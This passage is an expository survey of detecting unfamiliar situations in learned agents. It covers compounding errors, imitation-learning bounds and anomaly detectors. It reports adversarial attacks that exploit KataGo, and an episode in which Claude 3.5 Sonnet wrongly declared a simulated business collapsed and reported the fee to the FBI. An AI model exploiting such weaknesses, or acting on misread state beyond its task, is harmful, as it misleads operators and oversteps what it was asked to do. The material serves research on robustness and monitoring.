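| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's 65 percent win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27 percent at 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but 4 percent at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks used in its training.

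The new variations that succeeded at high search settings all used rings, but differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues found that these differences were subtle to people, who can defend against all the versions about equally well, but that the defended networks did not generalise smoothly from one version to another. The December 2023 network also had a weakness that involved no ring, in which it gave away two stones for no good reason and then lost a larger fight. The attacker that exploited this won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits after using 6 percent as much computation as the network's own training.

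*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result, though on an easier test. It alternated transformer layers with conventional ones. The conventional network lost to the original ring attacker in 70 percent of 720 games that began with a ring on the board, while the mixed network lost 24 percent. These were fairly small networks trained on human games. More importantly, the attacker had not trained against them, and in the earlier work retrained attackers broke each defence.

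By August 2026 KataGo had a transformer network of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the game-analysis service AI Sensei, describes it as much stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. These improvements do not show how well it would resist an attacker trained specifically against it, and the earlier transformer's 78 percent loss rate is a reason for caution. Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it once misjudged, but that the fundamental problem is "still unsolved" because there are too many possible configurations to cover with examples.

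### How often the unfamiliar goes badly

Trained agents may handle most unfamiliar situations well, and the Go experiments partly support this. Wang and colleagues tried several odd strategies that they had written by hand, and none worked well against the patched KataGo. Training the ring attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. So strange play alone seldom defeats KataGo. The attacker's 97 percent win rate measures how badly KataGo does against an opponent that has searched for its weakest point, not how often an agent fails in unusual conditions that nobody chose, such as bad weather for a self-driving car.

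Driverless cars have a similar record. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that they are very adept in normal conditions but have trouble in unexpected ones, such as a rolling roadblock by police. Waymo says its cars' rate of serious crashes is 95 percent lower than that of human drivers, a figure Rivers (2026) repeats in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The figure covers any unfamiliar situations the cars met, so it would be hard to explain if they usually failed in them.

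Even a small failure rate matters when there are many attempts. Waymo's November recalls appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Suppose, for illustration, that each car met one unfamiliar situation a day and handled 999 out of 1,000 well. The fleet would handle four or five badly every day. Most of those errors would probably cause no harm, but some would happen near a pedestrian.

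The failures would also tend to happen at the same time. Ice can cover a whole city overnight, and cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake on it. The ring attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

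An agent can stay confident in situations it is about to mishandle, so operators need a separate detector. For example, the Go program KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 percent through most of the games it went on to lose.

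## How an agent's own actions make failures accumulate

An agent's own actions help produce its next observations. If a robot arm grips a cup slightly off-centre, the next camera image shows a tilted cup. Tilted cups may be rare in the training data, so the arm's next movement is also more likely to be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, uses a misaligned grasp to explain this feedback. It warns that a policy can copy its training examples closely and still fail when it runs on its own.

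The case for early detection relies on this feedback, because an anomaly that stayed small would seldom justify stopping a machine. How fast errors accumulate depends mostly on whether and how soon the agent returns to familiar situations.

### Changes the agent causes

Researchers call a change like the moved shelf passive non-stationarity. The spilled goods are an example of active non-stationarity, which the agent's own behaviour causes. An active change can affect the agent itself. A warehouse robot that bends a wheel against a shelf moves differently afterwards, even when its policy issues the same commands.

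An agent can also reach unfamiliar states when its environment has not changed. If a car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the physics stays the same, but its cameras now show the road from an angle that rarely appears in recordings of careful drivers. The agent can correct the drift by steering back, but it cannot fix a bent wheel that way. Most of the theory on accumulating errors deals with drift.

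The feedback also complicates experiments. Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. They added sensor faults to recordings of finished flights but injected action and dynamics faults while the lander flew, since a recording holds only the actions the policy chose for a healthy craft. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the same faults and describes a jammed actuator, where at each step the machine may repeat its last action instead of carrying out the new one. At the highest setting, it repeats one action until the episode ends. The policy keeps responding to the results, which takes the machine into states that training never included.

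Edited recordings omit this feedback. To simulate a delayed sensor, experimenters replace each observation with an older one but keep the recorded actions unchanged. A real policy would have acted on the delayed observations, which would have changed its trajectory.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the agent has a small probability ε of leaving the situations it knows. The cause may be its own mistake or an outside event. Suppose also that it never gets back. The probability that it has left by step t is

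1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ ≈ εt

as long as εt is small. Adding up these probabilities over the whole task gives the expected number of steps in unfamiliar situations:

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ εT²/2

Now add a monitor that returns the agent to a familiar situation d steps after each departure. The agent leaves about εT times and spends d steps away each time, so the expected number is about

εTd

The table shows both cases for ε = 0.001 and d = 10.

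| Steps in the task | Unfamiliar steps if the agent never returns | Unfamiliar steps with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 5 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | about 368 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | about 9,000 | about 100 |

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. For that row, the approximation εT²/2 gives 500, while the exact sum is 368. The approximation is too high once εT is no longer small, because an agent can leave only once.

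While εT is small, the monitor reduces the number of unfamiliar steps by a factor of T/(2d). In a task of 20 steps with d = 10, that factor is 1, so the monitor doesn't reduce them at all. The argument for early detection is therefore much stronger for a robot that works all day than for one that makes a single quick movement.

The calculation assumes that the monitor catches every departure. If it misses one in ten and the agent never returns from those, the expected number at 1,000 steps rises from 10 to about 56. A monitor that caught every departure but took 50 steps to correct each one would do slightly better. On long tasks, a few missed departures can do more harm than considerable delays in correction.

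The number d also includes the time after an alarm until the agent is back in a situation its training covered. Stopping does not always achieve that. For example, a robot that halts among fallen boxes is still in an unfamiliar situation if its training didn't include them.

### The quadratic bound for imitation learning

The same T² appears in a well-known result about imitation learning. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation as a separate example, with the expert's action as the correct output. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this breaks an assumption of ordinary machine learning, that a learner's predictions do not affect its later inputs.

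Let ε now be the average probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert visits. Let J be the total cost over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, so that a lower J is better. Then the learned policy π and the expert π* satisfy

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The reasoning is similar to the calculation above. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the states the expert would have visited, so the small error rate applies. After that, every remaining step may have a cost of 1. The bound lacks the factor of one half because mistakes may cluster at the start. If the learner errs only at the first step, with probability εT, and then incurs a cost of 1 at each of the T steps, the expected cost is exactly T²ε.

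An example that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take from earlier work shows that mistakes can accumulate even if a later mistake cancels them. A program predicts a sequence, and each prediction depends on the one before. The formula they give for the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

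With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, a program makes one mistake on average if it always receives the correct previous item, and about 284 if it receives its own previous prediction instead.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task and a policy learns from the record. The policy then performs the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each state that it reached. The developers add these examples to the data, train again and repeat. The guarantee becomes

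J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on states that the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. It plays the same part as d in the monitor's εTd, since both measure how much a single departure costs before things are back to normal. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns.

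One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy steered from the game's images five times a second, and the kart moved at a fixed speed. With plain cloning, training on more laps of human driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15. In a Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

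DAgger remains a standard remedy, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant of it. It takes up the expert's time, however, and Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) add in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that people find it hard to name the right action at each moment for a machine they are not controlling.

### When the agent gets back by itself

The first calculation assumed that the agent never returns. Suppose instead that it has a probability r of returning at each step. Its average absence is then 1/r steps, and the expected number of unfamiliar steps is about εT/r. With r = 0.1 this is 10 steps in 1,000, the same as with a monitor that needs ten steps, so the monitor would add little.

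Whether machines recover like this depends on stability. A marble in a bowl rolls back after a nudge, unlike a marble on a hill. In control theory, a system is exponentially stable if the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) points out that many robots get some stability from a simple low-level controller, which keeps pulling the arm towards the target position that the policy outputs. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the strength of that pull changes the growth of a cloned policy's errors.

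In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how often errors shrink on 12 simulated robot tasks, including inserting tools and opening drawers. He disturbed one movement by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs for 24 steps. He classified a state as one where errors shrink or grow only if the gap clearly changed by a factor of two or more.

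Depending on the task and the source of the states, the gap shrank in 0 to 5.5 percent of states and grew in 3 to 31 percent. In most states it did not clearly do either. Most of the growth came in the first few steps. For the simplest lifting task, the gap counted as growing in 70 percent of states over 8 steps but in only 21 percent over 24, because it rose quickly and then levelled off.

Goyal then let the policy observe the result of the disturbance and choose new actions at every step, as a deployed policy would. This often stopped the gap from clearly growing but seldom made it shrink (in 3 to 88 of the tested states, depending on the task). The policies had learned from demonstrations that contained no examples of recovery, which probably explains much of the result. The experiments were all simulated, and each contained a single disturbance, so they do not show how several errors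 combine.

An error that persists for 24 steps fits the assumption of no return better than the assumption of quick recovery. But if the gap levels off at a centimetre, the arm may still be in situations its training covered well, which would not count as a departure.

### How severe the worst case is

The T² bound describes the worst case, and Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes to show when to expect it. In the easy regime, the policy can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, so enough data drives ε towards zero and few errors accumulate. In the hard regime, the policy cannot represent the expert's behaviour and will reach some states that the expert never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless an expert helps again.

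In the middle regime, which they call Goldilocks, the policy is imperfect but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most TCuε. With C = 10, u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this bound is 10, while the quadratic bound is 1,000. They propose training methods that use a simulator to remove the factor C without asking the expert again. They suspect that this regime is common in practice.

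They found that plain cloning did well on the usual simulated tests. With 25 demonstrations, a cloned one-legged hopper scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, and a simulated running animal scored slightly more than its expert. They attribute this to the tests being too easy, and contrast them with problems reported from self-driving. A human driver who is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago. A policy that can observe its previous action may learn to rely on it, so braking once by mistake leads it to keep braking, and the car stays stopped. A detector that looks at single images might miss this, since a car stopped in an ordinary street looks normal.

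Theorists showed in 2024 that when an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as the moves in a board game, a suitable training objective can sometimes remove the effect of task length on how much reward the agent loses relative to the expert. The objective, called log loss, heavily penalises a policy that gives a low probability to the expert's action. The result requires the total reward for a task to stay bounded however long the task lasts. That fits a job that either succeeds or fails, but not one in which every extra minute off course does more harm. In experiments on Atari video games, the reward lost relative to the expert did not grow as the games got longer, which matched the theory.

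The theoretical results are much worse for continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitating agent's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable and the expert is smooth and predictable. If a deviation grows by 10 percent per step, 1 millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

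The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Any smooth policy that copies the expert well enough therefore destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of a system built for the proof, sending random commands or none at all caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settled by itself and the learned policies kept disturbing it. A fallback that stopped issuing commands would have worked well in such a system, but many machines do not settle by themselves.

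The theorem covers smooth policies that react only to the current state and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on that state. It does not apply when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Zhang and colleagues analysed two methods that fall outside it. One is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking at new observations. On a stable machine, this gives a flawed policy fewer opportunities to amplify its own errors. The other is to add random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the data include corrections. This noise matched more elaborate methods on a simulated runner and beat DAgger on a simulated humanoid.

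Researchers still disagree about why action chunking works. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that it does reduce compounding errors, but that policies choosing one action at a time from an older observation did at least as well across 90 simulated household tasks. They also argue that chunking has an effect like averaging several models. According to Goyal's measurements, a short chunk may end while an error is still growing.

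### Agents that learn from their own mistakes

Behaviour cloning is especially prone to accumulating failures because all its data come from the expert. An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts for itself during training, so when it drifts towards the kerb, it receives lower rewards and can learn to recover, much as an agent trained with DAgger can learn to recover from an expert's corrections. This is one plausible reason why adding reinforcement learning to imitation learning reduced Waymo's simulated driving failures, though the policy may also have learned things from the reward that were missing from the human examples.

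Training by interaction protects an agent only against mistakes it made in its training environment. It does not prepare the agent for ice or a bent wheel if the simulator had neither. KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games and still lost in ring positions that rarely arose in them. Agents trained offline have even less protection, and if their data contains only an expert's behaviour, the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to them too.

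For a well-trained reinforcement learning agent, ε mostly reflects how often the outside world produces something new, while feedback from the agent's own actions determines how long each departure lasts and how far it goes.

### The moved shelf as a chain of events

The table breaks the warehouse story from Müller and colleagues into events. The last two go slightly beyond the original.

| Event | What an alarm could respond to | What a stop would still save |
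|---|---|---|
| Someone moves a shelf into the robot's route. | Another robot's scan disagrees with the map. | Everything, at the price of a new route |
| The robot approaches the shelf. | The camera image differs from those of normal runs. | The shelf, the goods and the robot |
| The robot pushes against the shelf. | The robot moves less than its commands predict. | The goods, if the shelf is still upright |
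| Goods fall and block the aisle. | Objects lie on a floor that was clear in training. | The robot's wheels and sensors |
| The robot drives over the goods and bends a wheel. | The robot keeps veering off its commanded path. | Other shelves and nearby robots |
| A second robot enters the same aisle. | The first robot has stopped reporting progress. | The second robot |

The best time to catch a problem is while the robot is still approaching the object. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a method that suits this stage, tested on a robot reaching for a door handle. The robot compares each camera image with images from normal runs and treats a large enough difference as an anomaly. If something covers the handle, the robot can change its movement before it hits the obstacle.

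Collisions also mean that d is not constant. Suppose that arranging a new route takes two minutes, and that clearing the aisle and replacing the robot takes 40. An alarm that comes five seconds too late then adds 38 minutes, and the formula εTd with a fixed d would leave out nearly all of that time. A delay in the alarm matters most just before an event that the agent cannot undo.

The robot's policy may not make things worse after the collision. If it stops the robot whenever there is no progress, the chain ends at the third event without a detector. Many industrial robots also have bumpers or similar devices to stop them, and a detector has to be judged by what it adds to these.

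### A collision and a fire at Ocado

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and a fire followed. The robots run on rails on top of a large grid and lift crates of groceries from the stacks below. About 100 firefighters attended. Ocado said the fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid, but the company had to halt work at the site and cancel orders.

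Central traffic software plans the robots' routes and directs them by radio, so the case is evidence about how failures spread in an automated warehouse but has no direct bearing on learned policies. As in the shelf example, a local fault led to a larger event that stopped work far beyond where it began. An unfamiliarity detector might have helped little before the collision, since robots pass close to one another all day. A check for two robots heading for the same square would have been more useful.

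Learned warehouse agents could accumulate errors without any collision. For example, an agent that controls how fast packages enter a sorting line, like the offline agent for package throughput described earlier, might set the rate slightly too high, causing a queue to form downstream. The agent then observes a longer queue, and if the queue is longer than any in the historical data, it has to extrapolate. If it misjudges that state and keeps the rate high, the queue grows further. Each package is normal and every sensor works, so the useful signal is the queue length, and a fixed limit on it might work as well as a learned detector.

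### Long-running language-model agents

Software agents built on language models show a similar pattern over much longer runs. Vending-Bench, a test that Andon Labs published in 2025, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business with 500 dollars and a daily fee of 2 dollars. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and arranges restocking. Every model tested had some runs that went off course, often after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempt to restock failed. It concluded that the business had collapsed, declared it closed, and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The early misreading stayed in the text the model worked from, so each later decision built on it. Checking the stockroom after the first restocking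 error would have exposed the mistake while it was still easy to fix. Across the test, breakdowns showed no clear link to when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory did not explain them. Newer models do much better. In a harder version of the test that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about 8,000 dollars on average in early 2026.

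## Detectors and the signals they read

Most detectors for agents learn only from normal operation because, as Müller and colleagues explain, normal data are usually cheap to collect, whereas anomalous data are rare, expensive and never complete. Developers therefore cannot train an ordinary classifier to separate the two. Instead, they record the agent in conditions they consider normal and fit a model to the record. Each new moment then gets an anomaly score, z, which rises as the moment departs from the model.

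A detector may score a single observation, the policy's choice of action, the result of that action, or the last few seconds of operation. The signal it scores determines which anomalies it can find and how soon.

### Distance from known states

The simplest method is to keep the recorded states and measure how far a new state lies from them. A nearest-neighbour detector finds the k recorded states u₁ to u_k that are closest to the current state s and averages the distances:

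z = (‖s − u₁‖ + … + ‖s − u_k‖) / k

This needs no training beyond storing the record, but the detector has to search the record at every step.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the record with a summary, namely the mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together:

z = (s − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (s − μ)

λI adds a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With one variable, z is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, z also depends on how usual their combination is. Suppose a car's speed averages 15 m/s with a standard deviation of 5, and its gap to the vehicle ahead averages 30 metres with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation is 0.9, because cars leave more room at higher speeds. A car at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres has a z of about 1. At the same speed with a gap of 20 metres,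 z is 20, although speed and gap are each still one standard deviation from their averages.

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the normal states form a single oval cloud. Kernel density estimation doesn't assume any such shape. It places a small bump over every recorded state, adds the bumps to estimate a density p(s), and uses −log p(s) as the score. It works poorly when the state has many variables.

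All these methods treat rare states as anomalous, which can cause errors. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found such errors in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing an object with an arm. In both, the machine quickly reaches a stable position and stays there. The opening movement is normal but takes up little of each episode, so density-based detectors scored it as more anomalous than the later disturbance. With very small disturbances, AUROC fell as low as 0.23, where 0.5 is chance.

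A distance detector fails in the earlier icy-road example for a different reason. Early in the stop, the combination of the car's speed and gap is ordinary, so the score stays low until the car is already too close. Mittag and colleagues point out that a delayed sensor is even harder to detect because every late reading is a state the agent was in a moment ago.

### Distance inside the policy network

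Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to the policy network's own features. These are the numbers f(s) in the network's second-to-last layer, from which the last layer calculates the action probabilities. The researchers ran a trained policy, compressed its features to fewer dimensions, sorted them by the action the policy chose, and calculated a mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c for each action c. A new observation gets its distance from the nearest group:

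z = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

If the features in each group follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the threshold can be calculated without any examples of anomalies. With ten features, 5 percent of normal observations lie at a distance above 18.3 from their own group. Since the score is the distance to the nearest group, a threshold of 18.3 should cause false alarms on at most 5 percent of normal observations. The rate could be higher if the features are not Gaussian.

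Bad observations in the record inflate the covariance, which makes later anomalies look closer to normal. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a robust version, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the record. When the record was contaminated, the robust version did as well as the ordinary one or significantly better.

The detectors were tested on Atari games with random noise, with noise designed to mislead the policy, and with images from other games. Müller and colleagues object that this is ordinary pattern recognition, since an image from another game looks so different that a general vision model could very likely detect it. Moving a shelf in a warehouse changes a robot's view far less.

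### The policy's own uncertainty

A policy that chooses from a list of actions already produces probabilities, and their entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

z = −Σ_a π(a | o) log π(a | o)

This costs almost nothing and needs no extra model. The hope is that the policy will hesitate between actions when it meets something new.

This can fail, as in the earlier example of a robot that reads an obstacle's position x, from −1 to 1. When the obstacle is straight ahead, at x = 0, steering left and steering right each have a probability of one half, and the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69. At x = 1 it is 0.37. When the broken sensor reports the impossible position x = 10, the entropy is practically zero. The detector therefore gives its highest score to an ordinary obstacle and its lowest to the faulty reading.

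Haider and colleagues note that an early detector based on action entropy had been tested only on a simple grid world and a lunar lander with two kinds of change. They also note that it suits only algorithms that estimate a value for each action. Müller and colleagues add that it ignores the order of the observations.

Another approach measures uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of M models that differ slightly in their training. Each model learns from its own random resample of the record, and in detectors for agents the models usually predict the next state. The score is the variance of their predictions ŝ₁ to ŝ_M around the average prediction s̄:

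z = (‖ŝ₁ − s̄‖² + … + ‖ŝ_M − s̄‖²) / M

The models' predictions should differ most where the models had little training data. Measuring this difference requires only the current state and the planned action, so a detector could in principle raise an alarm before the agent acts.

In practice, the spread of predictions is a weak signal. When Haider and colleagues used it as the score in four simulated tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the error of the same models' predictions. They suspect that the models often make the same mistake with the same confidence. This would happen on ice if all the models had learned from dry roads. They would all predict a normal stop, so the spread would stay small despite the ice.

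### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input x to a shorter description with an encoder f and rebuilds the input from that description with a decoder g. Developers train it on normal data only. The score is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version:

z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The compression forces the network to exploit regularities in the data. For example, if the two angle-of-attack vanes on a Boeing 737 MAX always agreed in training, the network could save space by storing one number for both. It would then reconstruct readings that differ by 21 degrees as two equal numbers, at least one of them wrong by 10.5 degrees or more. But a flexible autoencoder may learn to copy inputs in general, including anomalies, so the error stays low.

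Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, use a relative of the autoencoder to estimate how probable the next state is, given the current state and action. They combine it with conformal prediction, a way of setting a threshold that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Conformal prediction sets aside n scores from normal operation and counts how many of them, m, are at least as high as the new score. The new moment then gets a value of

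p = (m + 1) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 held-out scores are at least as high as the current one, p is 0.03. Raising an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less produces false alarms in at most 5 percent of normal moments on average, provided that new normal moments are interchangeable with the held-out ones. This condition is hard to meet because successive moments of one drive are so alike. Limiting false alarms also does not determine what share of the anomalies the detector will catch.

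### Prediction error of a dynamics model

The best-known detector that compares a dynamics model's predictions with what actually happens is PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model of Haider and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. The finished policy runs for 50 episodes in its training environment, and the developers record every state, action and next state. They use 45 episodes for training and keep 5 to set the threshold.
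2. Five neural networks learn to predict the next state, each from its own random resample of the data. For every state variable, a network gives a mean μ and a variance σ².
3. During operation, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all.
4. It compares each of them with the state s′ that actually followed, and the smallest error becomes the score.

For a state with n variables, the error of one sample ŝ is

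d = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − s′ᵢ)²

In training, each network minimises the following loss, added up over all the variables:

(s′ − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

The first term penalises errors, but less where the network has predicted a large variance. The second penalises large variances, so the network can't lower its loss by predicting a large variance everywhere. Together, the terms let the model account for moments that are always noisy.

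Because the detector uses the smallest error, one good prediction out of 1,000 is enough for a moment to count as normal. With unlimited samples, some prediction would land near any outcome, however abnormal, but Haider and colleagues did not see this with 200 samples per network. They also tried scoring the probability density of the observed state directly. This worked almost as well for the cart and pole, which has 5 state variables (0.95 against 0.96), but clearly worse for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 23 (0.84 against 0.93). With many state variables, small errors add up and make normal states look improbable.

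The disturbances in the main test were heavier body parts, an outside force, and scaled, shifted or noisy actions. The table gives the average AUROC for severe versions, which changed the original values by up to 100 percent. RIQN, an earlier detector, predicts future observations from past ones without using the agent's actions.

| Detector | Cart and pole | HalfCheetah | Pushing arm | Reaching arm |
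|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbour, states only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbour, with actions and next states | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

In the cart-pole task, the policy corrected even severe disturbances, losing only 2 percent of its reward and staying among familiar states. Distance detectors therefore had little to detect, while PEDM detected the altered effects of each action. That alarm may not be useful, because the policy was still performing well. When the researchers changed values by only 1 percent, PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58 and the policies' rewards hardly changed. The researchers consider those misses tolerable.

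### The icy road again

Suppose a dynamics model has learned from dry roads and the detector checks it ten times a second. During the first tenth of a second of hard braking from 15 m/s, the model predicts that speed will fall by 0.7 × 9.81 × 0.1 = 0.69 m/s, to 14.31 m/s. On ice it falls by only 0.2 × 9.81 × 0.1 = 0.20 m/s, to 14.80 m/s. A speed sensor accurate to a tenth of a metre per second easily detects this difference. The car's position would hardly reveal it, since the car is only about 2.5 centimetres further along than predicted.

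The detector registers nothing before the car brakes, because the car holds 15 m/s as predicted. Gentle braking would not reveal the ice either. The ice in this example allows braking at almost 2 m/s², so a car that brakes at 1 m/s² slows exactly as it would on a dry road. The difference appears only when the car needs more grip than the road can give, which in this example is too late to prevent the collision.

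In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) used the CARLA driving simulator to test a detector based on a model of the training environment's dynamics. They report that it responds to subtle changes in dynamics with few false positives, but describe the evaluation as preliminary.

A dynamics model also misses unfamiliar situations that obey the usual physics. Haider and colleagues considered only tasks in which the agent observes the full state and nothing depends on events long past. PEDM would therefore not have helped the Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer. The states in the paper's tests had 5 to 23 numbers, and predicting the next image from a car's cameras would involve far more.

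### Prediction in both directions

A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong, or only that the moment is hard to predict, as when a robot's foot strikes the ground. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* tested a way to tell these cases apart using an idea from physics. A film of a breaking glass looks implausible when played backwards, unlike a film of a swinging pendulum, and physicists have exact results about how much more probable one direction is than the other.

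The detector, ACTI, uses two learned models. The forward model q_f estimates how probable the next state is, given the current state and the action. The reverse model q_r estimates how probable the current state is, given the next state and the same action. ACTI takes the difference of their logarithms:

i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

If a moment is hard to predict in both directions, both terms fall and the difference should stay about the same. The detector then compares i_t with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same step of normal episodes:

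z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z_t.

The study compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. The main comparison used four faults: noisy sensors, sensors that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. ACTI had the highest average AUROC (0.958), ahead of PEDM (0.917) and the time-series detector DEXTER (0.905). ACTI was also faster than PEDM, taking 1.7 microseconds to score a step compared with 222.

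In another planned comparison, the researchers tested ACTI against a version that lacked only the reverse model. This forward-only version had a slightly higher AUROC, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it raised the alarm about two steps earlier. The reverse model therefore did not improve detection, and the researchers offer two possible reasons. Comparing each score with normal scores from the same time step may already remove most of the difficulty that the reverse model was meant to cancel. The two models' errors may also rise and fall together because both learn from the same transitions with the same action labels.

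The gains came from more ordinary changes. At a medium level of disturbance, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised AUROC by 0.040 but delayed the alarm by four steps. At 0.1 seconds per step, a car moving at 15 m/s would travel another 6 metres in that time. Comparing scores with those from the same time step in normal episodes, rather than with one overall average, raised AUROC by 0.009 and brought the alarm forward by 16 steps. Giving the models the agent's action added only 0.010, probably because the policies nearly always took the same action in the same state, so the state already implied the action.

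The researchers recommend the forward-only version. Their result is a warning about claims for new detectors, because they would have credited ACTI's success to the physics if they had compared it only with other people's methods.

The study also tested an addition that scores unusual combinations of state and action, to catch agents that enter unfamiliar but predictable situations. The addition did not improve AUROC, and it delayed the alarm by almost five steps. However, all four faults disturb the transitions themselves, so the addition had little chance to help in this test.

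### Patterns over time

Dust on a camera lens distorts every image in the same way, so its errors persist from one step to the next. A detector that checks single steps may find each error too small to matter. Nasvytis and colleagues designed a test around this problem. They trained policies with random noise in the system and then, partway through each test episode, linked each noise value Y to the one before:

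Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh random noise and φ determines how strongly the past carries over. The overall size of the noise stayed the same, so only its pattern changed.

The detector DEXTER takes the last ten observations and treats each state variable as a separate time series. For each series, it calculates 794 features, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores the features of each variable, and DEXTER averages the scores across variables.

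An isolation forest cuts the data at random until each point stands alone, and counts the cuts. Take the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50. A random cut between 10 and 50 separates 50 from the rest at once with a probability of 37/40, or 93 percent, whereas isolating 11 always takes at least two cuts. The standard score is

2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts a point needs over many random trees and c is the number expected for an average point. Scores close to 1 indicate an anomaly.

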